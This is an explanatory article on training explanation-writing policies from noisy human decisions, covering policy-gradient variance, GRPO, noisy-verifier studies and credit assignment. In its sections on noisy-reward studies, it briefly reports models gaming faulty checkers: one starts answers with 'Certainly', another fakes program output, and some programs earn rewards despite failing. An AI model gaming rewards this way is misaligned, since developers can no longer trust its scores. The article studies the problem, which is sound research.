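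Recipients are right 70% of the time with the first list of cues for the Quartus post and 45% of the time with the second. Suppose the policy writes the first list with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) and the second otherwise. At *z* = 0, it writes each list half the time, and ∇ log π is +0.5 for the first list and −0.5 for the second. The policy gradient is then 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.45) = 0.0625, which is positive, so training should make the first list more common. An estimate from one raw decision is +0.5 with a probability of 35%, −0.5 with a probability of 22.5%, and 0 otherwise. These estimates average exactly 0.0625, but their standard deviation is 0.37, about six times the gradient.

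Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove that this holds generally. If each observed reward is the true reward plus a random error that averages zero, the estimate still averages exactly the policy gradient. For an explanation that gets a single reward at the end, the errors add at most

σ²*W*²/*K*

to the variance of the estimate, where σ² is the variance of the error, *W*² is the average squared size of ∇ log π, and *K* is the number of explanations scored. Their theorem assumes that the error has the same distribution for every explanation. Decisions break this assumption slightly, because a decision's variance is 0.21 at 70% accuracy and nearly 0.25 at 45%. The result survives, since the error still averages zero for each explanation and its variance never exceeds 0.25.

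Unlike noise, bias in the reward can shift the average gradient estimate. Timor and colleagues show that this shift equals the gradient of the average bias, and that scoring more explanations does not reduce it. Only bias that varies between explanations causes a shift. If volunteers are 5 percentage points less accurate than professional editors with every list, the policy gradient is the same for both groups. But if editors are right 45% of the time with the second Quartus list and volunteers are right 75% of the time, the gradient from volunteers is 0.25 × (0.70 − 0.75) = −0.0125, and training makes the list that is worse for editors more common.

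### How little one decision reveals

The Quartus lists are unusually far apart. Suppose instead that a policy's explanations for one case differ in true accuracy with a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 60%. The variance between explanations is then 0.05² = 0.0025, while the variance of a single decision is about 0.24. If each explanation gets *n* decisions, the reliability of its score is

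0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.24/*n*).

With one decision each, this is about 1%. Reaching 50% takes 96 decisions per explanation, and reaching 80% takes 384. Larger differences between explanations help a lot:

| Decisions per explanation | Reliability if explanations vary by 5 points | Reliability if they vary by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 4% | 14% |
| 24 | 20% | 50% |
| 96 | 50% | 80% |
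| 384 | 80% | 94% |

Reliability is also the share of an observed advantage that a developer should expect to be real. An explanation followed by a correct decision scores 100%, 40 points above the average of 60%. If reliability is 1%, that explanation's true accuracy is probably about 0.4 points above average. Explanations followed by a wrong decision are about 0.6 points below average, so the two groups differ in true accuracy by about 1 point.

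### Baselines and groups of explanations

Basic REINFORCE wastes much of the information in a reward. A correct decision makes an explanation more probable even if recipients nearly always get that case right, and a wrong decision changes nothing. Most algorithms therefore subtract a *baseline*, usually an estimate of the average reward, so that explanations with above-average rewards become more probable and those with below-average rewards become less probable. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the policy gradient, because the probabilities of all possible explanations must add up to 1 and an equal push on every explanation therefore cancels out.

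The average reward for the two Quartus lists is 57.5%. Subtracting this average as a baseline reduces the standard deviation of a single estimate from 0.37 to 0.24 and the variance by about 60%. If the developer could use the true accuracies as rewards, the baseline would remove all the variance in this example, because either list would give an estimate of exactly 0.0625. The remaining noise therefore comes from the recipients' decisions.

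Shu and colleagues used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which gets its baseline from the explanations themselves. The policy writes eight explanations of the same post, and each gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

All eight explanations are about the same post, so subtracting the average removes the effect of the post's difficulty and much of the effect of people's bias towards "Human-written". It can't remove the effect of chance, which differs for each decision. The algorithm also applies the same advantage to every word of an explanation, whether or not that word influenced the recipient.

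Suppose all eight explanations are equally good, each leading to a correct decision 60% of the time, and each gets one decision. Ideally the policy wouldn't change, but that happens only if all eight decisions are correct or all eight are wrong, which has probability 0.6⁸ + 0.4⁸ = 1.7%. The other 98% of groups change the policy. In the most common result, five correct decisions and three wrong ones, five explanations get an advantage of +0.77 and three get −1.29.

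Dividing by the standard deviation makes some of these pushes worse. When a post is so easy that only one of eight recipients gets it wrong, the explanation that person happened to read gets an advantage of −2.65. So one careless click does more damage on an easy post than on a hard one. Averaging more decisions doesn't make the pushes smaller. With 100 decisions each, the scores of eight equally good explanations would still differ by about 5 points by chance, and the division would scale those differences up to a standard deviation of 1.

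*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes two variants of GRPO that bear on this problem. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the random pushes would be a tenth as large with 100 decisions per explanation as with one. DAPO discards groups in which every reward is the same. This helps when most questions are too easy or too hard for a model, but DAPO would discard only 2% of the groups in this example.

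### What the policy can still learn

The random pushes have no consistent direction, so they partly cancel as the policy is trained on more posts. A habit that improves explanations of many posts gets a small push in the same direction each time. The policy gradient therefore pools decisions across cases, much as a comparison of two policies does.

Suppose half of all lists have some feature that raises accuracy by 10 points. Shu and colleagues used batches of 128. If that means 128 lists with one decision each, the measured benefit of the feature has a standard error of about 9 points per batch, and the update favours the feature about 88% of the time. If the feature raises accuracy by only 2 points, the update favours it about 59% of the time. Over all 27,000 lists, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, which is small enough to detect even the 2-point benefit. For a feature that appears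 in 1% of lists, the standard error would still be about 3 points at the end of training.

A policy trained on raw decisions could therefore learn a few common habits, but hardly any of the finer differences between explanations. This may be less of a handicap than it seems, because the simulator-trained policy appears to have improved mainly by pointing people towards the correct author more often. On AI posts in the original data, the direction of the list made a difference of 28 points. A gap that large would be detectable in a single batch, provided the policy's lists for the same post differed enough in direction. Shu and colleagues did not train a policy on raw decisions, so it is unknown how much of the improvement such a policy would have achieved.

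Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out in *Rate or Fate?* how fast GRPO learns from a checker that makes random mistakes. Their answer depends on *Youden's index*, the probability that the checker accepts a good output minus the probability that it accepts a bad one. In their model, the average advantage of good outputs exceeds that of bad ones by this index divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The policy improves when the index is positive, but more slowly when it is close to zero, and gets worse when it is negative.

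The same formula applies to explanations. If people decide correctly 60% of the time with good explanations and 50% of the time with bad ones, the index is 0.10. An automatic checker that reversed the correct verdict at random 45% of the time would have the same index. The average push towards good explanations is then about a tenth as strong as with a perfect checker.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors mostly affect how fast a model learns, not where it ends up. But their equations describe the average path of training and leave out the random variation caused by small batches. A real training run may also stop before a model slowed by noise catches up. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' experiments on writing Python, a model scored 20.8 with clean rewards and between 14.6 and 16.0 with an index of 0.3. Many developers also penalize a policy for drifting away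 from the original model, as Shu and colleagues did. Noise weakens the average effect of the reward but not the penalty, so the policy stays closer to where it started, however long training lasts.

### More decisions per explanation or more explanations

A developer who trains on raw decisions faces the same choice as one who collects data for a simulator, between measuring each explanation more accurately and scoring more of them. Timor and colleagues reduce this choice to one quantity. Let *c* be the price of scoring one explanation and σ²(*c*) the variance of the error at that price. A budget *B* pays for *B*/*c* explanations, so the variance that noise adds to the policy gradient is proportional to

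*c* × σ²(*c*).

The best price minimizes this product. The paper analyzes three ways the noise might depend on the price.

In the first, the variance is proportional to 1/*c*^*p*. If *p* is greater than 1, doubling the price more than halves the variance, so the developer should buy the most accurate scores available. If *p* is less than 1, the cheapest scores are best. Averaging several people's decisions gives *p* = 1, because four decisions cost four times as much as one and have a quarter of the variance. The product of cost and variance is then the same for any number of decisions, so the bound doesn't favor any particular number.

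The second possibility is that the variance falls in a straight line as the price rises, reaching zero at some maximum price, say $10. The product of price and variance is then zero at $10, highest at $5, and close to zero again at very low prices. The developer should therefore buy either perfect scores or very cheap ones, rather than anything in between. Human decisions don't fit this pattern, because no affordable number of them removes the noise completely.

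In the last case, part of the noise remains however much is spent. This could happen if everyone who receives an explanation comes from one class whose students have discussed the task. Asking more students doesn't remove the error they share, so the best option is the cheapest one, which is to ask one student per explanation and use a different class for each explanation.

The rule can also help in choosing which question to ask. In an earlier example, asking people for a probability instead of a button press reduced the required sample by a factor of 1.6. If the longer question costs 30% more, the product of cost and variance falls by about 19%, so the change is worthwhile.

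The bound covers only the variance that comes from noise in the rewards. The estimate also varies because the policy happens to write some explanations and not others, and only scoring more explanations reduces this *sampling variance*. In the example where explanations vary by 5 points, and with a good baseline, the total variance for a fixed budget is roughly proportional to

(*g* + *md*) × (0.0025 + 0.24/*m*),

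where *g* is the cost of writing an explanation, *d* is the cost of a decision and *m* is the number of decisions per explanation.

If writing explanations costs nothing, it is best to collect one decision per explanation. Collecting four per explanation would take only 3% more decisions for the same precision, but 20 would take 20% more and 96 about twice as many. One is still best if writing an explanation costs less than 1/48 as much as a decision, and a short list of cues from a language model almost certainly costs less than that. If the two cost the same, for instance because an expert had to check every explanation before anyone saw it, the best number would be about 10.

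In *Instruction-Conditioned Motion Control for Robotic Arms*, Huang, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write instructions for moving cubes with a simulated robot arm. A second model, which did not change during training, turned each instruction into five programs. Each program earned 1 if it appeared to put the cubes in the right places and 0 if not, and the instruction's reward was the average of the five scores. The second model corresponds to the recipient here, since the same instruction can lead it to write a good program one time and a bad one the next.

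Of the 640 instructions in the main run, 269 got five zeros, 69 got five ones and 302 got a mixture. A third of all rewards were ones. If every instruction had been equally good, chance would have produced only about 86 sets of five zeros and two or three sets of five ones. The counts imply that differences between instructions account for roughly half the variance of a single reward, compared with 1% in the example of human decisions. With rewards this reliable, averaging over several programs per instruction is a poor use of programs. If extra instructions cost nothing, using the same number of programs to test five times as many instructions, once each, would have cut the variance of the policy gradient to about a third.

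Huang and colleagues ran each version only once, so the training results can't settle the question. The share of rewards equal to 1 rose from 31.6% to 35.3% with five programs per instruction and from 25.0% to 30.6% with one. The recorded cost of generating code was $6.88 with five programs and $1.40 with one.

Their records also show a bias that averaging did not remove. The success message came from the same text stream as the program's own output, and at least 19 rewards of 1 in the main run went to programs whose logs recorded misplaced cubes. All five rewards for one instruction were 1, although the log of the only program the researchers saved recorded a cube 95 centimetres from its target, when the tolerance was 5 centimetres.

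### Two studies that seem to disagree

Two papers from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about noisy rewards. Both concern tasks with automatic checks, but their results are often the closest available evidence on how much noise a policy can tolerate.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the open model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. The reward was the share of three tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed the test results for all 16 of the model's answers to a problem, making a new random choice each time the problem came up. They then measured performance on 90 other problems with correct tests.

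Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems and replaced some of the reference answers with wrong answers that the model had produced, which stayed the same throughout training. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained entirely on such answers did almost as well as one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked that dataset, found that 16.4% of its supposedly wrong answers were right, and removed those correct answers.

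The table gives the percentage points lost compared with clean training. The Python figures compare the best scores during training. The 50% figure for maths is the range for several improved versions of GRPO, which did about as well as GRPO itself.

| Share of problems affected | Python, rewards reversed at random | Maths, fixed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.4 | |
| 30% | 2.1 | |
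| 40% | 8.3 | |
| 50% | 30.1 | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| 100% | | 9.8 |

The results conflict less than the titles suggest. With 10% noise, both losses were small. With 50%, the supposedly harmless noise did far more damage than the other kind, but the percentages mean different things in the two studies. Reversing half the rewards at random leaves a Youden's index of zero, so the test results carry no information. When half the reference answers are wrong, a correct solution still earns a reward on the other half of the problems, and an incorrect solution earns one only if it matches the reference.

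A fairer comparison is the share of the benefit of correct rewards that each kind of noise removes. In the Python study, performance fell by about 30 points when test results carried no information, so clean results added about 30 points. Reversing 20% of them removed at most about 1 of those points, or 3%, although the confidence interval extends to a loss of about 3 points. In the maths study, a model trained only on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in the right format, so correct answers added about 10 points. Making 10% of them wrong removed 1.5 of those points, or 15%. By this measure, fixed wrong answers are considerably more harmful at low rates than reversed test results.

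There are two plausible reasons. Random reversals change each time a problem comes up, so they tend to cancel out, while a fixed wrong answer pushes the model the same way in every pass. The model also already tended to give these wrong answers, so it found them easily, and it earned 149% more reward on them than on the correct ones. Zhu and Kang tried a method for correcting noisy rewards, but it didn't help even with the true error rates, because it assumes that errors are independent of the question.

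They found that human mistakes did similar damage. In a sample of 600 exercises on turning questions into database queries, 372 of the reference queries were wrong. Models trained on the corrected versions were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate.

### Whether the type of noise explains the difference

The two studies used different tasks, models and training settings, so comparing them can't show that the type of noise caused the difference. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, training two models on sums with decimals and changing only the kind of error in the reward. With correct rewards, the share of right answers rose from about 20% to about 90%.

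Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Some systematic errors that withheld deserved rewards had the same effect. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

Systematic errors that gave undeserved rewards did much more harm. When any answer containing "Certainly" earned the full reward, the model learned to start with that word and stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for clean training, according to the figures in Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write something that looked like a program and make up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that the result depended on how often the model already used the rewarded phrase and on whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average.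 The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to the harm, because errors rare at first could become common once the model learned to trigger them.

Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their survey that the type of error explains most of the apparent disagreement between the Python and maths studies. However, in one study they describe, a Qwen model coped well when rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the general impression of robustness may partly reflect that family of models.

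### What kind of noise human decisions contain

Most of the noise in decisions is random. Luck varies independently from one recipient to the next, and no wording can reliably produce a lucky guess. This noise resembles the noise in the Python study in that respect, but there are two important differences.

One is that luck affects each explanation separately, while the main Python experiment reversed the rewards of whole groups. Occasional reversals leave the other groups correctly ranked, but separate errors scramble the ranking within every group. When Plesner and colleagues applied 10% noise to single answers or single tests instead of whole groups, Qwen3 8B's best score fell by 3.6 to 4.6 points instead of about 1. They ran these versions only twice each, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

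The other difference is the amount of noise. A 10-point accuracy gap corresponds to reversing 45% of rewards, but the Python study tested separate errors only at 10%. Youden's index is 0.80 with 10% reversals and 0.10 with 45%. The number of scored outputs needed to measure a difference equally well is proportional to the inverse square of the index, so 45% reversals require 64 times as many outputs as 10%. Each Python run used about 200,000 scored programs, which automatic tests can check at almost no cost. Using 64 times as many would take about 13 million human decisions. The finding that an imperfect checker is good enough therefore gives little support to training on raw decisions.

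Decisions also contain some systematic error, mainly from incorrect ground truth. Every time a post with the wrong label comes up, misleading explanations get more reward than helpful ones. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the average advantage of a generally helpful feature shrinks by 20%. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse. For example, if doctors regularly miss a disease in one group of patients and their diagnoses serve as the ground truth, the policy will learn to write explanations that lead others to miss it too. Shu and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they knew where every post came from, but few practical tasks have labels that reliable.

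A decision simulator removes most of the random noise in raw decisions but makes systematic errors that a policy can exploit. If the reward came from raw decisions instead, a phrase that the simulator overrates would stop earning extra reward as soon as real recipients saw it.

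## Finding which part of an explanation helped

HD-RL's list for the Quartus post has nearly 90 words and gives five cues: a carefully balanced disclaimer, an emotional appeal, generic academic phrases, smoothly structured sentences and vague technical references. If the recipient presses "AI-written", the list gets 1 point, but that point doesn't show which cue affected the decision, or whether any did. Working out how much each part contributed is the *credit assignment* problem. A developer who solved it could keep the useful cues, drop the rest and focus training on the words that helped.

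### Switching cues on and off at random

The most reliable approach is an experiment. Suppose a language model writes one cue of each of these five types for every post, and the website independently gives each cue a 50% chance of being shown. There are then 2⁵ = 32 possible lists. Statisticians call this kind of experiment a *factorial design*.

The *main effect* of a cue is the average reward of lists that include it minus the average reward of lists that don't. Each group contains about half of all decisions. The other four cues appear equally often in both groups, so their effects cancel. The developer can repeat this calculation for each cue using the same decisions, so every decision helps estimate all five main effects.

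Suppose each cue raises accuracy from 55% to 60%. Detecting a gap of that size takes 1,530 decisions per group, as calculated earlier, which gives these totals for five cues:

| Design | Total decisions |
|---|---|
| Five separate experiments, each with two groups | 15,300 |
| One group per cue and one shared group without cues | 9,180 |
| One factorial experiment | 3,060 |

Single cues may well have smaller effects. If a whole list has an effect of 10 points and its five cues contribute equally, each contributes 2 points, and the factorial experiment needs about 19,400 decisions, nearly as many as Shu and colleagues collected in four months. No single post could attract that many readers, so the experiment would measure the effects of types of cues, averaged over many posts. Dropping a cue also shortens the list, so the developer may want to replace it with a neutral cue to separate the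 cue's effect from the effect of length.

Main effects can be misleading when cues overlap. Suppose recipients are right 55% of the time without any cues, and 65% of the time with the balanced-disclaimer cue, the smooth-sentences cue or both, because either cue is enough to suggest an AI. Each cue adds 10 points when the other is absent and nothing when the other is present, so each has a main effect of 5 points. A developer could drop either cue without losing accuracy, but dropping both would lose 10 points. The difference between a cue's effect with and without another cue is their *interaction*, which is 10 points here.

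Interactions are usually much harder to measure than main effects. Gelman (2023) explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. With *N* decisions, each with standard deviation σ, estimating a main effect means comparing two halves of the data, which gives a standard error of 2σ/√*N*. Estimating an interaction means comparing four quarters, which gives a standard error of 4σ/√*N*, twice as large. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the main effect's, and matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many decisions. For 5-point main effects, that is about 49,000 decisions. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction, and the interaction estimates that reach significance average more than three times the true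 value.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. If the interaction is as large as the main effect, the study needs 4 times as many decisions as it did for the main effect. If it is twice as large, as with the two overlapping cues, the study needs no more decisions than before. The research methods blog Data Colada gives a matching figure for partial overlap: if 100 people are enough to test one effect, testing whether a second factor removes 70% of it takes 800.

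A developer can therefore expect to find cues that make each other redundant, but not subtler combinations. Redundancy may be common in this task, because a fourth cue may add little once three already point towards an AI.

### Learning which components to show

A factorial experiment keeps showing bad combinations until it ends. The bandit methods described earlier avoid this, and they can choose among components as well as whole explanations. *Learning to Explain Selectively* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2022) tried choosing components this way in Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players see a question word by word and can interrupt to answer. An AI displayed its current best guess throughout. The system could add four kinds of help: a list of alternative answers, similar questions from the training data, highlighted words, and an "autopilot" that advised the player when to answer. Highlights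 could appear on the question, the similar questions or both, which made 20 configurations.

The system chose one configuration for each question with an algorithm called LinUCB, which predicts each configuration's score from facts about the player, the question and the AI's guess. It then adds a bonus to uncertain predictions and picks the highest total, so it tries configurations that have high predicted scores or little data. The score depended on when the player answered as well as whether the answer was correct. A correct answer earned 0.3 points halfway through the question and 0.05 at the end.

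Twenty experts played a tournament of 144 questions, and twenty crowdworkers answered 60 questions each. Some had the adaptive system, while others always saw every kind of help, saw only the autopilot's advice, or got a random configuration each time. Players with the adaptive system scored highest in both experiments. Experts using it also beat the AI playing alone, while crowdworkers using it roughly matched the AI and did only slightly better than crowdworkers who saw every kind of help. But with 20 people split among four or five conditions, each condition had four or five people, so one or two strong players could have produced these differences.

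Feng and Boyd-Graber found that the system at first mostly showed the alternative answers. After about 60 questions it settled on ranking highlights first, similar questions second and alternatives third. This matches the ranking from their earlier experiment, which is mildly encouraging, though three items would fall into the expected order by chance one time in six. The crowdworkers' game ended at about the point where the experts' ranking settled.

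Learning this quickly depended more on the components than on the configurations. If the system had chosen at random among the 20 configurations, each would have come up about three times in 60 questions, but the list of alternatives would have been on for about 30 of them and off for the rest. Feng and Boyd-Graber kept the number of options small to limit the data the system needed, so they didn't let it change the help in the middle of a question or decide how many words to highlight. A language model that writes its own cues has far more than 20 options.

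Adaptive systems learn faster when they get a separate score for each component, called *semi-bandit feedback*. A decision reward is *full-bandit feedback*, a single result for everything the person saw. *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) introduces Ardent, an algorithm for this harder case. A person first names the object in a blurry image. An AI then gives its own answer and shows explanations one at a time for as long as the person wants more. Ardent learns which explanations to show first from only the person's final answer.

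Ardent does this with a simple model of persuasion, in which each explanation multiplies the person's odds on an answer by an unknown factor. Suppose someone thinks an image is 30% likely to be a truck and 70% likely to be a ship, and the AI suggests a truck. An explanation with a factor of 2 changes the odds from 30:70 to 60:70, or 46%. A second explanation with a factor of 3 changes them to 180:70, or 72%. If the person then answers "truck", factors of 2 and 3, 3 and 2, or 6 and 1 would fit that answer equally well. Ardent keeps many guesses about the factors and gives more weight to those that predicted the final answers well. It gradually separates the effects of the explanations as people see them in different combinations.

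Thirty-two volunteers, split into three groups, tested Ardent on 70 images chosen to be difficult. Accuracy was 83.4% with Ardent, 76.1% with explanations in random order, and 75.7% with the one explanation each person had named as their favourite beforehand. The paper gives a *p*-value below 0.01, although its confidence intervals imply about 0.02 for the comparison with random order. Each group had roughly 11 people, so some of the gap may also come from differences between the people in each group.

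Ardent's objective was agreement with the AI, whether or not the AI was right. This is a risky substitute for a decision reward. The AI was right on only half of these images, while people's first answers were right 72.5% of the time, so making people follow all its answers more often would have lowered their accuracy. Chan and colleagues expected explanations of wrong answers to look nonsensical and put people off. The results for images fit that expectation, but a fluent list of cues can sound sensible even when it supports a wrong answer.

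### Searching existing decisions for helpful phrases

Developers can also look for useful cues in decisions they have already collected. Shu and colleagues took the lists from all six of their policies, removed text quoted from the posts, and compared the phrases in lists that led to more than 50% correct decisions with those in the remaining lists. They gave each phrase a *z-score*, which is the difference in its frequency between the two groups divided by the standard error, with an adjustment that keeps common filler words from dominating.

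On AI-written posts, phrases beginning with "broad", such as "broad requests", ranked highest. They appeared in 10.2% of the successful lists and 5.5% of the others, for a z-score of 2.75. "Balanced" scored 2.61, and "colloquial idioms" scored −2.09. On human posts, "conversational phrasing" and "grammatical slips" were associated with correct decisions, and "rhetorical" with wrong ones.

A score of 2.75 would be convincing for a phrase chosen in advance, because chance produces a score that far from zero only 0.6% of the time. But the six policies wrote about 4,000 lists, which must contain far more than 100 different phrases, and among just 100 unrelated phrases with no effect, the most extreme score would typically be about 2.7. After a Bonferroni correction, 2.75 would be significant only if the researchers had tested no more than eight phrases, and they name 13 in their results. The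 outcome is also very noisy. People who saw lists from the prompt with examples made 716 decisions on 678 posts, so a list in that condition usually counted as "successful" because one person answered correctly after reading it.

The overall pattern is more persuasive than any single phrase. On AI-written posts, the phrases that went with correct decisions all suggest an AI, and those that went with wrong decisions all suggest a person. This agrees with the 28-point effect of a list's direction in the original data.

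Collecting more decisions would not remove *confounding*, which arises when a phrase tends to appear alongside something else that affects accuracy. Pooling six policies makes this likely. Suppose HD-RL used "broad" in 35% of its lists and the other policies used it in 2% of theirs, and that 63% of HD-RL's lists and 40% of the others were successful for unrelated reasons. The word would then appear in 9.9% of successful lists and 5.6% of the rest, almost exactly the reported figures, even if it helped no one. Comparing lists from the same policy would remove the effect of differences between policies, but a policy's cues also depend on the post. Cues about broad requests will appear mainly under vague posts, which may be easier or harder to judge.

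Social scientists face the same difficulties when they study how texts affect readers. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a 2016 study in which Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer looked for features of political candidates' biographies that influenced voters. Each biography is unique, so researchers can't expect to learn about others from the effect of one. They need a rule that reduces a text to a few features, such as whether the candidate is a lawyer. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) calls this rule a codebook function. Researchers often discover the rule by reading the texts or fitting a model to them. If they then test it on the same data, they may mistake noise for an effect.

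Their remedy is to split the data. A developer could search half of the posts for promising phrases, choose ten, and test only those on the other half. The correction for multiple testing then covers ten phrases instead of hundreds. Splitting takes about 20% more decisions than testing 500 phrases on all the data with the same power, but it protects against informal searching that nobody can count. Egami and colleagues estimate a feature's average effect over the other features that texts contain, much like a main effect in a factorial experiment.

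Splitting doesn't remove confounding, because a misleading association will usually appear in both halves. Researchers can try to adjust for everything else in the text, often using a language model's numerical representation of the text. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) show that this can fail because the representation also encodes the feature under study, so it can reveal almost perfectly which texts have that feature. Researchers then have few or no similar texts with and without the feature to compare. For example, if a model can use the representation to tell whether a list contains the word "balanced" with a 1% error rate, at most 10% of lists can have an estimated chance between 10% and 90% of containing it. Only those lists support a reasonable comparison.

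Neubrander and colleagues propose removing the words that define the feature before computing the numbers. The rest of the text can still show whether the post was vague or the list unusually long. In their simulations, this produced less bias than using the full text. The method works best for features tied to particular words, and it relies on the remaining text to capture every other relevant difference.

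A cue's effect also depends on how readers understand it. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) distinguishes the property a writer intends from the one a reader perceives. A developer may label "emotionally calibrated appeals" as a sign of an AI, but a reader who notices only the word "emotionally" may take the phrase as a sign of a person.

A small experiment can avoid most of these problems. The developer changes only one cue in a list. Under the Quartus post, for example, one version could call the disclaimer "carefully balanced" and the other "common in genuine student queries". If a coin toss decides which version each recipient sees, differences between posts and between the other cues can't bias the comparison. The developer can make the same kind of edit under several hundred posts and average the results. Detecting a 5-point effect then takes about 3,000 decisions, as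 in the factorial experiment, but this design answers only one question. A language model can write the edits, but someone should check that it hasn't also changed the length or tone.

### Dividing the reward among words

The credit problem also applies to individual words, because training algorithms adjust the probability of each word. GRPO gives every word in a list the same credit, so it also adjusts words that didn't affect the decision. Those adjustments cancel out over many lists, but they add noise. If all words contribute about equally to the noise and only the disclaimer cue affects the decision, limiting the reward to that cue's 18 words would remove about 80% of the noise that the reward adds to the policy gradient.

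We can't tell from one decision which words in an explanation matter, so that information has to come from other decisions or from a model. Several methods get it from the reward model. RED, described in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), fits a linear regression to a reward model's internal numbers to estimate how much each word adds to the total score. According to the survey, this worked better in training than giving every word equal credit.

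*S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the reward in two steps, first among sentences and then among the words of each sentence. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. When a list scores above average, training therefore reinforces every cue in it to some extent, including a misleading cue that lowered the score.

A decision simulator offers a more direct method, because it can score the same list with some cues missing. The simplest version, *leave-one-out*, removes one cue at a time and records the drop in predicted accuracy. It handles overlapping cues poorly. Suppose the simulator predicts 45% accuracy without any cues. The disclaimer cue or the smooth-sentences cue alone raises this to 60%, the two together raise it to 62%, and a third cue always adds 2 points, so the full list scores 64%. Removing any one cue lowers the prediction by only 2 points, so the three scores add up to 6 points,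 although the full list raised predicted accuracy by 19.

The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, averages a cue's contribution over every order in which the cues could be added. The disclaimer cue adds 15 points if it comes before the smooth-sentences cue and 2 points if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 8.5 points.

| Cue | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced disclaimer | 2 | 8.5 |
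| Smooth sentences | 2 | 8.5 |
| Third cue | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 19 |

Unlike the shares in *S2T-RLHF*, Shapley values can be negative, so they can penalise a bad cue in a good list. *SCAR* (2025) uses them to divide a preference reward among segments of text, by having the reward model score partial texts. For five cues, this means scoring 32 versions of each list. Scoring every version of HD-RL's 27,000 training lists would take about 860,000 simulator predictions, which is feasible and requires no new human decisions. Treating each of 90 words as a separate part would create too many versions to score, so a developer would have to sample them or group words. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) objects that token-level methods make training more complex and that many of them divide the reward by rules of thumb.

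However the developer calculates them, these scores measure how cues affect the simulator's predictions, not how they affect recipients. If the simulator overrates "carefully balanced", the Shapley value will credit that phrase with the whole error, and training will favour it more directly than before. Partial lists are another risk, because Shu and colleagues asked for two to six cues in every list, so a simulator trained on their data would have to extrapolate to lists with one cue or none. A factorial experiment can check the simulator's credits against real decisions, at least for broad types of cues. If the simulator credits disclaimer cues with 8 points on average and recipients gain only 2, the developer knows to distrust the part of the reward that comes from disclaimers.

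### Credit for later decisions

An explanation can also improve later decisions, which caused the carry-over problem described earlier. A reward based only on the current decision misses this benefit, but including later decisions adds their noise. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 10 points on the current decision and by 1 point on each of the next 11. Counting all 12 decisions roughly doubles the measured benefit, from 0.10 to 0.21 correct decisions per person. But it multiplies the variance by at least 12, so detecting the benefit requires about 1,000 people per group instead of 370.

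In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to train for both kinds of benefit. People chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person with certain goals and health problems. For each question, a system could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The researchers first collected data from 142 people, who answered 24 questions with the type of help chosen almost at random and 9 test questions without help.

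The system described each situation by five facts: the topic of the question, whether the AI was right, the person's knowledge at the start, their record on that topic, and their *need for cognition*, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. This made 64 possible states. An algorithm called *Q-learning* then estimated a value *Q* for each kind of help *h* in each state *s*, by repeatedly applying

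*Q*(*s*, *h*) ← *Q*(*s*, *h*) + α[*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *h*′) − *Q*(*s*, *h*)].

Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, and α sets the size of each adjustment. The maximum is the value of the best help *h*′ in the next state, and γ sets how much future rewards count. To maximise immediate accuracy, the researchers set γ to 0, which reduces *Q* to an average accuracy for each kind of help in each state. To maximise learning, they set γ to 0.99 and based the reward for earlier help on a later test answer on the same topic.

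There was little data for either purpose. The 142 people made 3,408 decisions on the 24 questions, or about 13 for each of the 256 combinations of state and help. An average over 13 decisions has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. There was even less information about learning, because each test answer served as the reward for four earlier questions, so the 3,408 learning rewards came from only 852 separate answers.

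The researchers tested the resulting policies on 316 new people and then on another 964, split into those with low and high need for cognition. In the table, the fixed policy always showed a recommendation with an explanation.

| Significant result | 316 people | 964 people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy led to more correct decisions than the fixed policy | Both groups | Both groups |
| Learning policy led to more learning than the fixed policy | Neither group | Neither group |
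| Learning policy led to more learning than the accuracy policy | Low need for cognition only | Neither group |

The accuracy policy also beat two other baselines in the larger test, one that always gave an explanation alone and one that chose help at random. In one group in each test, people using the policy were more accurate than the AI, for example with 77% correct against 73%.

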